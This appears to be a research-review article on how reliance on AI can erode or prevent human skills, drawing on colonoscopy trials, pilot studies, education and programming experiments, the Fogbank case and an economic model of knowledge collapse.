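An odds ratio compares the odds of finding something before and after, and a ratio of 1 means no change. The Norwegian interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no loss, but also with a considerable one. Starting from 28.3%, an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall to about 23%, a drop of 5 percentage points that is nearly as large as the one in Poland. Any odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 lies inside both intervals. If the two teams had measured the same thing, a real loss of about 2 to 5 points would fit both sets of results.

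### Was the fall in Poland real?

The Polish researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without an AI tool, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain that busier and more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas even without AI.

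The patients also changed. The later group was younger (a median age of 59 instead of 62), which would lower detection, but included more men (45% instead of 38%), which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that other differences between the groups probably remained. Zhou also notes that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their looking. That record would have let the researchers check whether the doctors were rushing.

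Other measures did not show a clear loss. The number of adenomas found per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but this could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per procedure. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) considers this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half. They also tend to be large, so a doctor who had become slightly less attentive might still see them while missing small ones.

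The two studies could be consistent if doctors began to overlook only tiny adenomas. The Norwegian measure excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so these misses would lower a doctor's score on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. The harm to patients would then be smaller than the Polish study's fall of a fifth suggests. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Pedersen and colleagues prefer to explain the difference between the Polish and Norwegian results by timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did the unassisted procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps the effect fades once doctors stop using the tool. The last Norwegian phase also covered many procedures for each doctor, so the average could have hidden a dip in the first few days. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may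 have paid little attention to the tool and so had little reason to become dependent on it.

The fall in the Polish study, if real, may not come from a lack of practice. The doctors had decades of experience and did nearly half of their later procedures without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. In an earlier laboratory study that they cite, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was marking polyps in colonoscopy videos. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the marks may search less actively when they are missing. Such a habit might form within three months, and it might be easier to undo than a lost skill.

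*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter by five Dutch researchers in the same journal, offers a more favourable reading. Doctors may stop scanning every frame because the tool does it, and give more attention to cleaning and exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. The researchers call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. In reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

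A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years after the introduction of an AI tool and found that their unassisted detection did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, presents this result as reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors may improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

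### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors, and researchers can test them in simulators without endangering anyone. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots' ability to scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand remained strong, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Pilots whose minds wandered while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

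Manual skill may be less durable than this suggests. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach to landing by hand in a simulator. Flying practice in the past few weeks predicted their precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Casner and colleagues tested far fewer pilots and may have missed small losses of precision that would not have made a landing unsafe. But Haslbeck and Hörmann compared different pilots at one point in time instead of following the same pilots over time. Long-haul crews also make only a few flights a month, so automation is not the only reason they lack practice.

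The Flight Safety Foundation describes another test, in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. Their performance on all five was below the level the United States requires for an airline transport pilot's certificate. Anyone who held that certificate had once met the standard, so this looks like a loss of skill. The pilots nevertheless believed they were still highly skilled, which is a problem for any safety system that relies on people to report when they are out of practice.

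The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how a loss of automation can lead to disaster. Over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the probes that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recovered. All 228 people on board died less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. In its 2012 report, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, listed the crew's lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude among the causes. That makes the crash a better example of never-skilling than of deskilling, at least for this part of the job. It still closely fits Bainbridge's account, because the crew had to take over from the automation in a rare and difficult situation they had not practised for.

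Regulators responded with advice and rules. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, told national authorities and airlines in a bulletin that constant use of automation does not maintain manual flying skills, though it credited automation with making flying safer overall. The US Federal Aviation Administration published guidance in 2022 on how crews should manage an aircraft's flight path. Since 2019 it has required airlines to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand when speed readings become unreliable, as they did on Flight 447.

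How well these measures work is less clear. Haslbeck and Hörmann's result is a reason to expect that regular practice helps, and they recommend extra training or more short-haul flying for long-haul crews. But pilots who practise more may differ in other ways, so a correlation between practice and skill does not show whether a rule would work. A better test would compare the same pilots before and after an airline changed its policy, preferably in situations they had not rehearsed. Accident statistics are a poor guide because crashes are rare and aircraft have improved over the same period.

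### Programmers and other professionals

There is a lot of concern about deskilling among programmers but little direct evidence of it. The only evidence Margondai and colleagues found was records from software tools and programmers' own reports, neither of which can show that AI caused a loss of skill. The best-known trial, which Lenharo (2026) describes in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, tested what 52 software engineers learned from a new task, so it is evidence about learning skills rather than losing them.

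In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), radiotherapy clinicians who used an AI tool to plan how to aim radiation at tumours said they had become less sharp at planning by hand and at checking the quality of plans. Some had started to defer to the tool even when it contradicted their own experience. One specialist feared that if the tool went down for a week, staff would be in trouble before they remembered how to work without it. These reports are impressions rather than measurements, and they could be wrong. The pilots who overrated themselves also misjudged their skills, but they missed a loss rather than imagining one.

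Lenharo also reports a survey in which 70% of American nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Their concern may help hospitals win support for training, but it does not show that anyone's skills have declined.

A 2018 study of accountants comes closer to showing what might happen when a system fails suddenly after people have depended on it for years. According to Lenharo, the accountants had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This loss is more serious than any measured in colonoscopy, and it followed a much longer period of dependence. The study covers only one group of accountants, but it suggests that studies lasting a few months could miss the worst effects.

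This evidence doesn't show that technology weakens the mind in general. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Healthier people may be more likely to use such technology, so the technology may not be the cause. Still, the finding is a reason to treat deskilling as the loss of particular skills that people no longer use, and to ask whether anyone will need each skill again.

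### Would the lost skills come back?

How quickly people can regain a vital skill matters as much as how much of it they have lost, but there is hardly any evidence about recovery. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect seen in Poland may disappear once doctors stop using AI, but they observed no loss in the experienced doctors they studied, so they could not test this. To measure recovery, researchers would need to test the same people without AI before, during and repeatedly after a long period of using it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in random order.

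How quickly people need to regain their skills depends on the job. An endoscopist who took a month to recover would miss some patients' adenomas, though a later examination might find many of them. The crew of Flight 447 had only minutes to respond. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would do, and that nobody should build the process if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

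Another open question is whether lost skill matters while the AI keeps working. If the tool does the job better than people ever did, patients may be better off even though their doctors have become worse at working alone. The Polish results are a warning against assuming this. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures. That was better than the 22.4% they managed without it in the same months, but below the 28.4% they had achieved before it arrived. After adjustment, the gap between the AI-assisted rate and the original one could be due to chance, and the extra workload could have affected it as well. If it is real, the tool was partly making up for a problem it had caused, and a trial that compared only the later procedures would have counted this as a benefit. (People who have lost a skill may also be worse at noticing when an AI is wrong.)

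Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance both with and without AI, and set aside periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. The measurements would show whether there is a problem. The AI-free periods may not be enough to solve it, because the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half their procedures without AI when their detection rate fell. If the cause was reduced effort or attention rather than lack of practice, hospitals would also have to find a way to keep doctors searching as carefully as they did before they had AI.

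## Do people who learn with AI acquire the skill at all?

The experienced doctors in the colonoscopy studies had learned their job before they had AI tools. People who train with AI from the start may never acquire the skill at all, a problem called never-skilling. Over several decades, this could matter more than deskilling, because experts retire and a society keeps a skill only if beginners learn it.

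Suppose people in a profession work for 40 years, so a fortieth of them retire each year, and from now on only half of the newcomers learn to do the job without AI. After ten years, 87.5% of the profession can still work without AI, and employers may not have noticed any change. After 40 years, the share is down to half. If no newcomers learn the skill, the share falls to 75% after ten years and to zero after 40. These numbers are invented, but in any profession the loss would be similarly slow, and the people who could still teach the skill would be the ones closest to retirement.

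### Practising with AI

People build skill largely by trying something, getting it wrong and trying again. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue that if an AI tool does the trying and revising for a learner, the skill may never form, even when the finished work looks as good as an expert's.

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report a randomised experiment that tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. The practice sessions covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in each of three grades. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group also had a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, which would give them the answers. A third had a version that used teachers' advice and gave hints instead. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

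Pupils with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice, but 17% lower on the exam, which they took without AI. Those with the guided tutor scored 127% higher in practice but about the same on the exam. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, pupils who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, so a teacher relying on practice scores or pupils' own impressions would have missed the problem.

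In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among professional programmers. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python code library for writing programs that do several things at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and those who had coded by hand averaged 67%. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

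The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check what an AI has written. Anthropic, the AI developer that ran the trial, suggests this is because the engineers without AI made more mistakes with Trio and had to fix them.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Twelve engineers who relied on it to write or debug their code averaged less than 40%, while another twelve who asked it to explain concepts or its code averaged 65% or more. But the researchers sorted people into these groups after watching recordings of them at work, so perhaps the more able engineers asked better questions and would have done well anyway.

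*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) shows how such a gap could matter when something breaks. Researchers planted a fault in apps that novices had built. The apps still seemed to work under ideal conditions. Novices who had used AI without restrictions looked for the fault in the buttons and the display, but it was in the code that fetched data. They had built the app without learning how that part worked.

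### Giving up sooner

AI may also make people less willing to persist with a hard problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials of this with 1,222 American adults. In each trial, one group could ask OpenAI's GPT-5 for help with a series of problems, then had to do three more without it. A control group worked without AI throughout. Participants in both groups could skip problems.

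| Trial | People analysed | Problems solved without AI (AI group, control group) | Problems skipped without AI (AI group, control group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to remove people who could not do fractions, but weak participants in the AI group, unlike those in the control group, could pass by copying answers. In the second trial, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The gap in skipped problems in that trial could have been due to chance, though it was clear again in the reading trial.

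In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they used AI mainly to get answers. Those people solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who asked it for hints and 77% for the control group. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. In both studies people chose how to use AI, so those who found the problems harder may have relied on it more.

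These trials are better evidence about effort than about never-skilling. Most adults learned fractions at school, so fractions were not a new skill for them. Liu and colleagues also tested participants immediately after a session of 10 to 15 minutes, and the effect might have worn off by the next day. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so an apprentice with a career at stake would have more reason to keep trying.

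### Learning from bad advice

A beginner who relies on AI may also acquire a flawed skill that passes for a real one, which medical educators call "mis-skilling". Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students read misleading explanations from an AI. These students made less accurate diagnoses than students who had no explanation, and their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right.

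Trained professionals can make the same mistake. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 758 consultants in which AI improved their work on 18 tasks but made them less likely to solve one problem that was beyond the AI's abilities. On that problem they were given plausible but wrong advice, and they had presumably lost no knowledge during the experiment.

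In both experiments the researchers picked cases in which the AI would mislead people. The results suggest that AI advice can lead people into mistakes they would have avoided on their own, but we can't tell from them how often this happens when the advice is usually good. An expert who is misled can at least compare the advice with years of earlier cases, while a student who has always had AI advice would have fewer cases to draw on.

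### People who did learn with AI

The best counterexample is a workplace study, also reported by Tsipursky, of 5,172 customer support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. They resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the newest and least skilled agents improved the most. When the assistant went down, agents who had used it kept some of their gains. These outages are close to the situation that matters for a catastrophe, because the AI disappeared unexpectedly and the work had to go on. However, they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and the study covered one kind of work at one firm.

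Tsipursky suggests that the agents learned because they adapted each suggestion, saw how the customer reacted and then handled another case. A pupil who copies an answer gets no such feedback. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Some older studies of beginners also found no harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), novices who had practised with an AI code generator did as well without it as novices who had never used it. A week later they did slightly better, though this could have been chance. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT gained 17%, while those who received no help gained 1.85%.

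In a November 2026 review of AI in education for Stanford University, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the papers published in the latest nine months, 201 reported trials or similar studies, but only 32 of those met the standard. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or guided their practice than when it produced work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

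In one trial in the review, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic. Those who could use AI knew more about it both immediately afterward and a week later, although the essays they then wrote without AI were no better overall. Results like this make it hard to argue that AI prevents learning in general. There is better evidence that people tend to learn less when they hand over the part of a task they were supposed to learn from.

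### How long does the evidence follow people?

Most of these researchers tested people within minutes of taking AI away, and some tested them again within about a week. Becoming a surgeon or a power-grid engineer takes years, so the experiments cover only a tiny part of the process. Walker and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether learning gains from AI last. Nobody yet knows whether the losses last either.

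*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025, and 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. The more a user's record suggested that AI was doing their practice for them, the more slowly they improved. This was not true of users who had places on teams for two elite competitions, the ICPC for university students and the IOI for school pupils. One possible reason is that selection without AI filters out people who use it to replace practice rather than support it. But the researchers inferred AI use from practice records, and people who were losing interest in programming might both practise less and copy more, which could also explain their slower improvement.

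Ordinary schooling also shows signs of lost learning. Walker and colleagues describe a study of an American mathematics platform on which some problems were plain text, easy to paste into a chatbot, while others involved graphs. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and did relatively worse on the text problems in supervised tests.

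*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why there is still no clear answer. Experiments can measure whether people are learning, but only in small groups. Records of AI use cover far more people but show what they produce with AI, not what they could do alone. A country could therefore lose the ability to train people for a job while all its usual measures of productivity were rising.

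### Who trains the next experts?

Formal education is only the beginning of most professional training. Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning that they can't fully write it down, and juniors pick it up by working beside them. If firms give junior work to AI, fewer people may get the chance to learn this way.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models a subtler problem that could arise even if every junior kept a job. People in the model are novices for one period and experts for the next. Each novice works for one expert and acquires that expert's level of skill. The best experts train several novices each, so their methods spread and every generation is more skilled than the last.

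Now suppose machines take over more of the novices' tasks. Output rises immediately because the machines do these tasks better. But the best experts need fewer novices, and the rest go to work for weaker experts. They learn less there and later have less to teach. Ide compares output with and without the extra automation:

Output ratio = (m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/L)^−(1−θ) × (1 − Δ/L)^(θn)

Here L is the amount of novice work each expert needed before the change, and Δ is the amount that machines take over. The ratio m/h compares the productivity of machines and novices, θ is larger when experts differ more in skill, and n is the number of periods since the change. The first two terms are the immediate gain. The third is the loss from poorer training, which grows with every generation.

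In Ide's example (L = 1.7, Δ = 0.5, m/h = 2 and θ = 0.5), output is at first 68% higher than it would otherwise have been. The advantage shrinks to 19% after two periods and disappears after three. By the fourth period output is 16% lower, though it is still growing, more slowly. Novices would pay for a place with the best experts, but they can't borrow against their future earnings, and their wages can't fall below zero. The experts therefore have too little reason to keep those places open.

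If AI saves the best experts so much time that they take on many more projects, they may instead train more novices than before. New kinds of junior work would also help. Ide thinks the early evidence better fits displacement of juniors, but nobody has tracked where the displaced juniors go.

Ide estimated that automating 5% of entry-level tasks would reduce long-run growth in the United States by 0.05 percentage points a year, according to *Learning by Doing*, an article from the American think tank AEI. After 50 years, output would be about 2.5% lower than otherwise. Even if Ide is right, a country could absorb that loss, which is far from a catastrophe. It might not cope so well if the missing experts were the people who knew how to restart a power grid, and an average for the whole economy would not show which experts were missing.

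*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models this kind of hidden loss inside a firm. In the model, juniors become experts only by practising work that AI cannot yet do, and there is less of it every year. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032 and only 9% in 2050, but its capacity for work that AI doesn't cover is 41% to 79% lower between 2035 and 2050. These figures depend on Catrinescu's assumption that experts form only through unaided practice with something at stake, and are not evidence for it.

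### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

In the United States, employers appear to be hiring fewer young people in some jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. It had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while their peers' employment had grown by about 10%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers seems to come mainly from reduced hiring rather than more dismissals.

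*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* does not attribute all of the gap to AI. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the paper's payroll data. But the gap remains when technology firms are excluded, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

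Evidence from other countries is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United Kingdom. But Catrinescu reports that the European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area to a general economic slowdown, and that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, considers the role of language models limited. Ide cites a Danish study in which chatbots spread widely with little measurable effect on earnings, and a Brazilian study in which AI seemed to displace young office workers but help young production workers.

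The cause matters because hiring usually recovers after a slowdown, whereas junior jobs lost to AI might not come back. But even a permanent fall in junior hiring would not prove that vital skills were being lost. A graduate who can't find office work might become an electrician, which could leave society better prepared for an outage. Payroll records also don't show whether the juniors who still have jobs are learning anything from them.

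### What helps people learn?

Bastani's experiment in Turkey suggests that AI tutors should give hints and withhold answers, but this does not always work. In a trial of 199 American college students described by Walker and colleagues, those who got the answer and an explanation straight away learned more than those whose chatbot first offered encouragement and hints. The tutor in Bastani's experiment used guidance from teachers, and the quality of that guidance may have mattered more than withholding answers.

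Requiring people to show what they can do looks more promising. In another trial that Walker and colleagues review, an AI tutor improved American middle-school pupils' results on the material they had practised, but only when they had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on. The order of practice can matter too. In a five-month Python course, 770 Taiwanese high-school students had the same AI tutor, but those whose exercises adapted to their behaviour did slightly better on a certification test taken without AI.

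Learners can't always tell when they should work without AI. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had questioned and examined virtual patients. Trainees with deadlines also have a reason to let the AI finish the job. Supervisors would therefore have to set aside some work for juniors to do unaided, and check the results. Catrinescu recommends giving juniors responsibility for tasks that AI does not cover, so that they face the consequences of their decisions.

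This costs money, and a firm that pays for it may lose the people it has trained to a rival that does not. Professions that people must be able to practise during an outage could avoid this problem by requiring unaided tests for every licence, so that all employers bear the cost. The tests would have to be repeated during a career to guard against deskilling.

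## Could a society lose knowledge that it needs?

A country can lose practical knowledge if the people who have it retire before teaching anyone else. In 2000, the United States began refurbishing the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by submarines, and needed more Fogbank, a secret material that American factories had made in the 1980s. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, says the country still had a small pilot plant, but few records of the process and almost no staff who knew it.

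The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, built a new factory and allowed two years to relearn the process. The factory opened about a year late. In March 2007, the NNSA found problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead arrived in September 2008, a year behind schedule. These problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute material, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready.

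Lost knowledge was only part of the problem. GAO points out that the factory's late opening accounts for almost exactly the length of the delay. The NNSA had also dropped the idea of a substitute in 2000 because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In its own review of an earlier warhead, the agency had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

The NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. Its statement, reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), conceded only that retirements had made it harder to restart production. But The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* cites a journal published by the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, which reported that almost all the institutional knowledge had been lost. The NNSA had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, about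 eight years after the refurbishment began, and described the new material as at least as good as the old. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, written by critics of the weapons programme, concludes that the task had only needed higher priority.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Better records would have helped with Fogbank, but some of what experts know is tacit and hard to write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no new designers, they would partly "uninvent" the weapons, and a later programme would have to rediscover much of the craft.

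They based this on interviews with American weapons designers and on the history of how nuclear weapons spread. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook on weapons design but gave up. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s, the United States had only about 50 good designers.

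In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's best historical evidence for the importance of know-how is the Soviet Union's first bomb. In 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet team set out to copy it. This took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. But Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war was a huge task, so missing know-how explains only some of that time.

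However, when MacKenzie and Spinardi did their research in the 1990s, every country known to have tested a nuclear bomb seemed to have succeeded at its first attempt, which would be surprising if the hardest parts could only be learned from experienced designers. Weapons designers also had a reason to stress the importance of their own judgement, because some were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

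Britain had similar trouble with submarines. RAND, an American research organisation, found that officials had greatly underestimated the effect of the long gap between designing earlier submarines and designing the Astute class. Scott reports in *UK submarine production faces uphill climb* that the industry lost knowledge and skills, which raised costs and delayed the boats.

Losing knowledge can even be desirable. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one way to make disarmament last. But these cases are mostly reassuring for a society that wants its knowledge back, because governments recovered what they needed, although it took years and money. However, they could draw on working industries, other laboratories and trained scientists, and nobody's survival depended on the result. If a society forgot how to restart a power grid,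 a delay of even a few months could be deadly.

### How AI could reduce shared knowledge

Weapons and submarine experts lost their skills when the work stopped. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines whether a field could lose its shared knowledge while the work continues, if AI takes away people's reason to learn.

A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of how diseases work and specific knowledge of the patient. Studying a difficult case provides both. The doctor's reward comes from treating that patient well, while most of the benefit of any general lesson goes to other doctors. If an AI system gives good advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to study the case, and the profession learns less from it. The profession's shared knowledge shrinks even though each doctor's choice is sensible.

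In the model, people estimate two numbers, one describing the world in general and one describing their own situation. An estimate succeeds if it falls within one unit of the true value. Its precision is 1 divided by its variance, so higher precision means less uncertainty.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | Precision of the community's general knowledge |
| e | Effort each person puts into learning, at a cost of e^α/α |
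| α | How steeply the cost of effort rises (always above 1) |
| λI | Precision about a person's own situation gained per unit of effort |
| λG | Precision added to general knowledge per unit of effort |
| I | Number of people who pool what they learn |
| σ⁻² | Precision about a person's own situation before any effort or AI advice |
| τA | Precision of the AI's advice about that situation |
| Σ² | Uncertainty added each period because the world changes |
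| ΔX | Extra value of getting both estimates right, beyond the value of the general one alone |

General knowledge changes from one period to the next as follows:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λG·I·e(t)) + Σ²

Everyone's effort adds λG·I·e to the stock of knowledge, X. Some of that knowledge goes out of date when the world changes, as when a new disease appears. X therefore falls because people stop keeping up, not because old books disappear. If the world did not change, Σ² would be zero and X could never fall. The model fits fast-changing fields better than it fits some of the knowledge that survivors of a catastrophe would need most, such as how to make water safe to drink, which changes slowly.

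People choose the effort at which a little more learning would cost as much as it is worth to them:

ΔX·G(X)·λI·g(σ⁻² + λI·e + τA) = e^(α−1)

Here G(X) = 2Φ(√X) − 1 is the chance that an estimate with precision X succeeds, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its slope at precision τ is g(τ) = φ(√τ)/√τ, where φ is the bell curve. Effort helps more when general knowledge is good, because specific knowledge is useless without it, and less when AI advice is good, because g falls as precision rises.

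Whether knowledge can collapse depends on α. When the stock of knowledge, X, is very small, people must make an effort proportional to X² to stop it shrinking, but the effort they choose is proportional to X raised to the power 1/(2(α − 1)). If α is below 5/4, that power is above 2, so as X shrinks, the effort people make falls faster than the effort needed, and a small stock of knowledge declines to zero. Collapse is then a stable state, meaning that a community close to it moves towards it. Once the AI's precision passes a threshold, a community ends in collapse however much it knew at the start.

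If α − 1 is above 1/4, better AI still reduces general knowledge, but the stock settles at a positive level. That level approaches zero as the AI's precision grows without limit.

### A worked example

Let α = 1.2, ΔX = 1, λI = 1, σ⁻² = 1, Σ² = 0.25 and λG·I = 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Since α − 1 = 0.2, each person's effort is the fifth power of G(X) × g(1 + e + τA).

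Without AI, X settles near 2.58. At that level G(X) is 0.892 and g is about 0.242, so effort is about 0.000467. Effort is multiplied by 10,000, which adds 4.67 to the stock. The next value of 1/X is 1/(2.58 + 4.67) + 0.25 = 0.388, which gives X = 2.58 again.

When an AI system with τA = 1 arrives, g drops to about 0.104. Effort falls to (0.892 × 0.104)^5, or about 0.0000068, which adds only 0.068 to the stock. The next value of 1/X is 1/(2.58 + 0.068) + 0.25 = 0.628, so X falls to 1.59. A decision succeeds only if both estimates succeed, so its chance of success is the product of their chances.

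| Period | X | Chance that the general estimate succeeds | Chance that the whole decision succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.58 | 89% | 60.9% |
| AI arrives | 2.58 | 89% | 75.1% |
| 1 period later | 1.59 | 79% | 66.8% |
| 2 periods later | 1.16 | 72% | 60.5% |
| 3 periods later | 0.91 | 66% | 55.6% |
| 10 periods later | 0.37 | 46% | 38.4% |

AI greatly improves decisions at first. Two periods later, decisions are slightly worse than before AI arrived, even though its advice is just as accurate. A study that measured only the first period would find a large improvement.

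With these numbers, any AI with a precision above about 0.32 eventually causes collapse. But the decline is slow and, for a long time, reversible. If the AI disappeared after ten periods, people would start learning again and X would be back above 2 within six more. Recovery without outside help would become impossible only after X fell to about 0.009, which would take more than 400 periods. The length of a period is unspecified, but by this calculation a permanent loss is far less likely than a long decline.

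However, recovery is probably too easy in the model, where people can learn as soon as they make an effort. The NNSA had plenty of motivation to make Fogbank and still needed years to do it.

Whether AI causes a collapse or a lasting improvement also depends on the assumption about how sharply people cut back their effort. With α = 1.2, a 1% fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by about 5%. In the example, AI reduced the reward by 57% and effort by more than 98%. If α is 2 instead, effort falls only in proportion to the reward. With λG·I set at 25.7 so that X still starts at 2.58, the same AI cuts effort by a little over half. X settles at about 2.04, and decisions succeed 72% of the time, compared with 64% before AI.

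### Keeping AI less accurate

Acemoglu and colleagues find that AI accuracy usually has a best level, beyond which the lost knowledge outweighs the better advice. They suggest that a regulator could add noise to AI recommendations. If general knowledge had already run low, the regulator would suspend the recommendations until people had rebuilt that knowledge, then permanently cap the AI's accuracy.

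A cap on accuracy would be hard to introduce. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, argue that no company wants to make its own product worse, and that a worldwide cap would need international agreement on accuracy, which is hard to define. They think rules for single professions are more realistic. A cap would also deliberately give people worse advice today, which in medicine could lead to deaths, to prevent a loss that nobody has yet observed.

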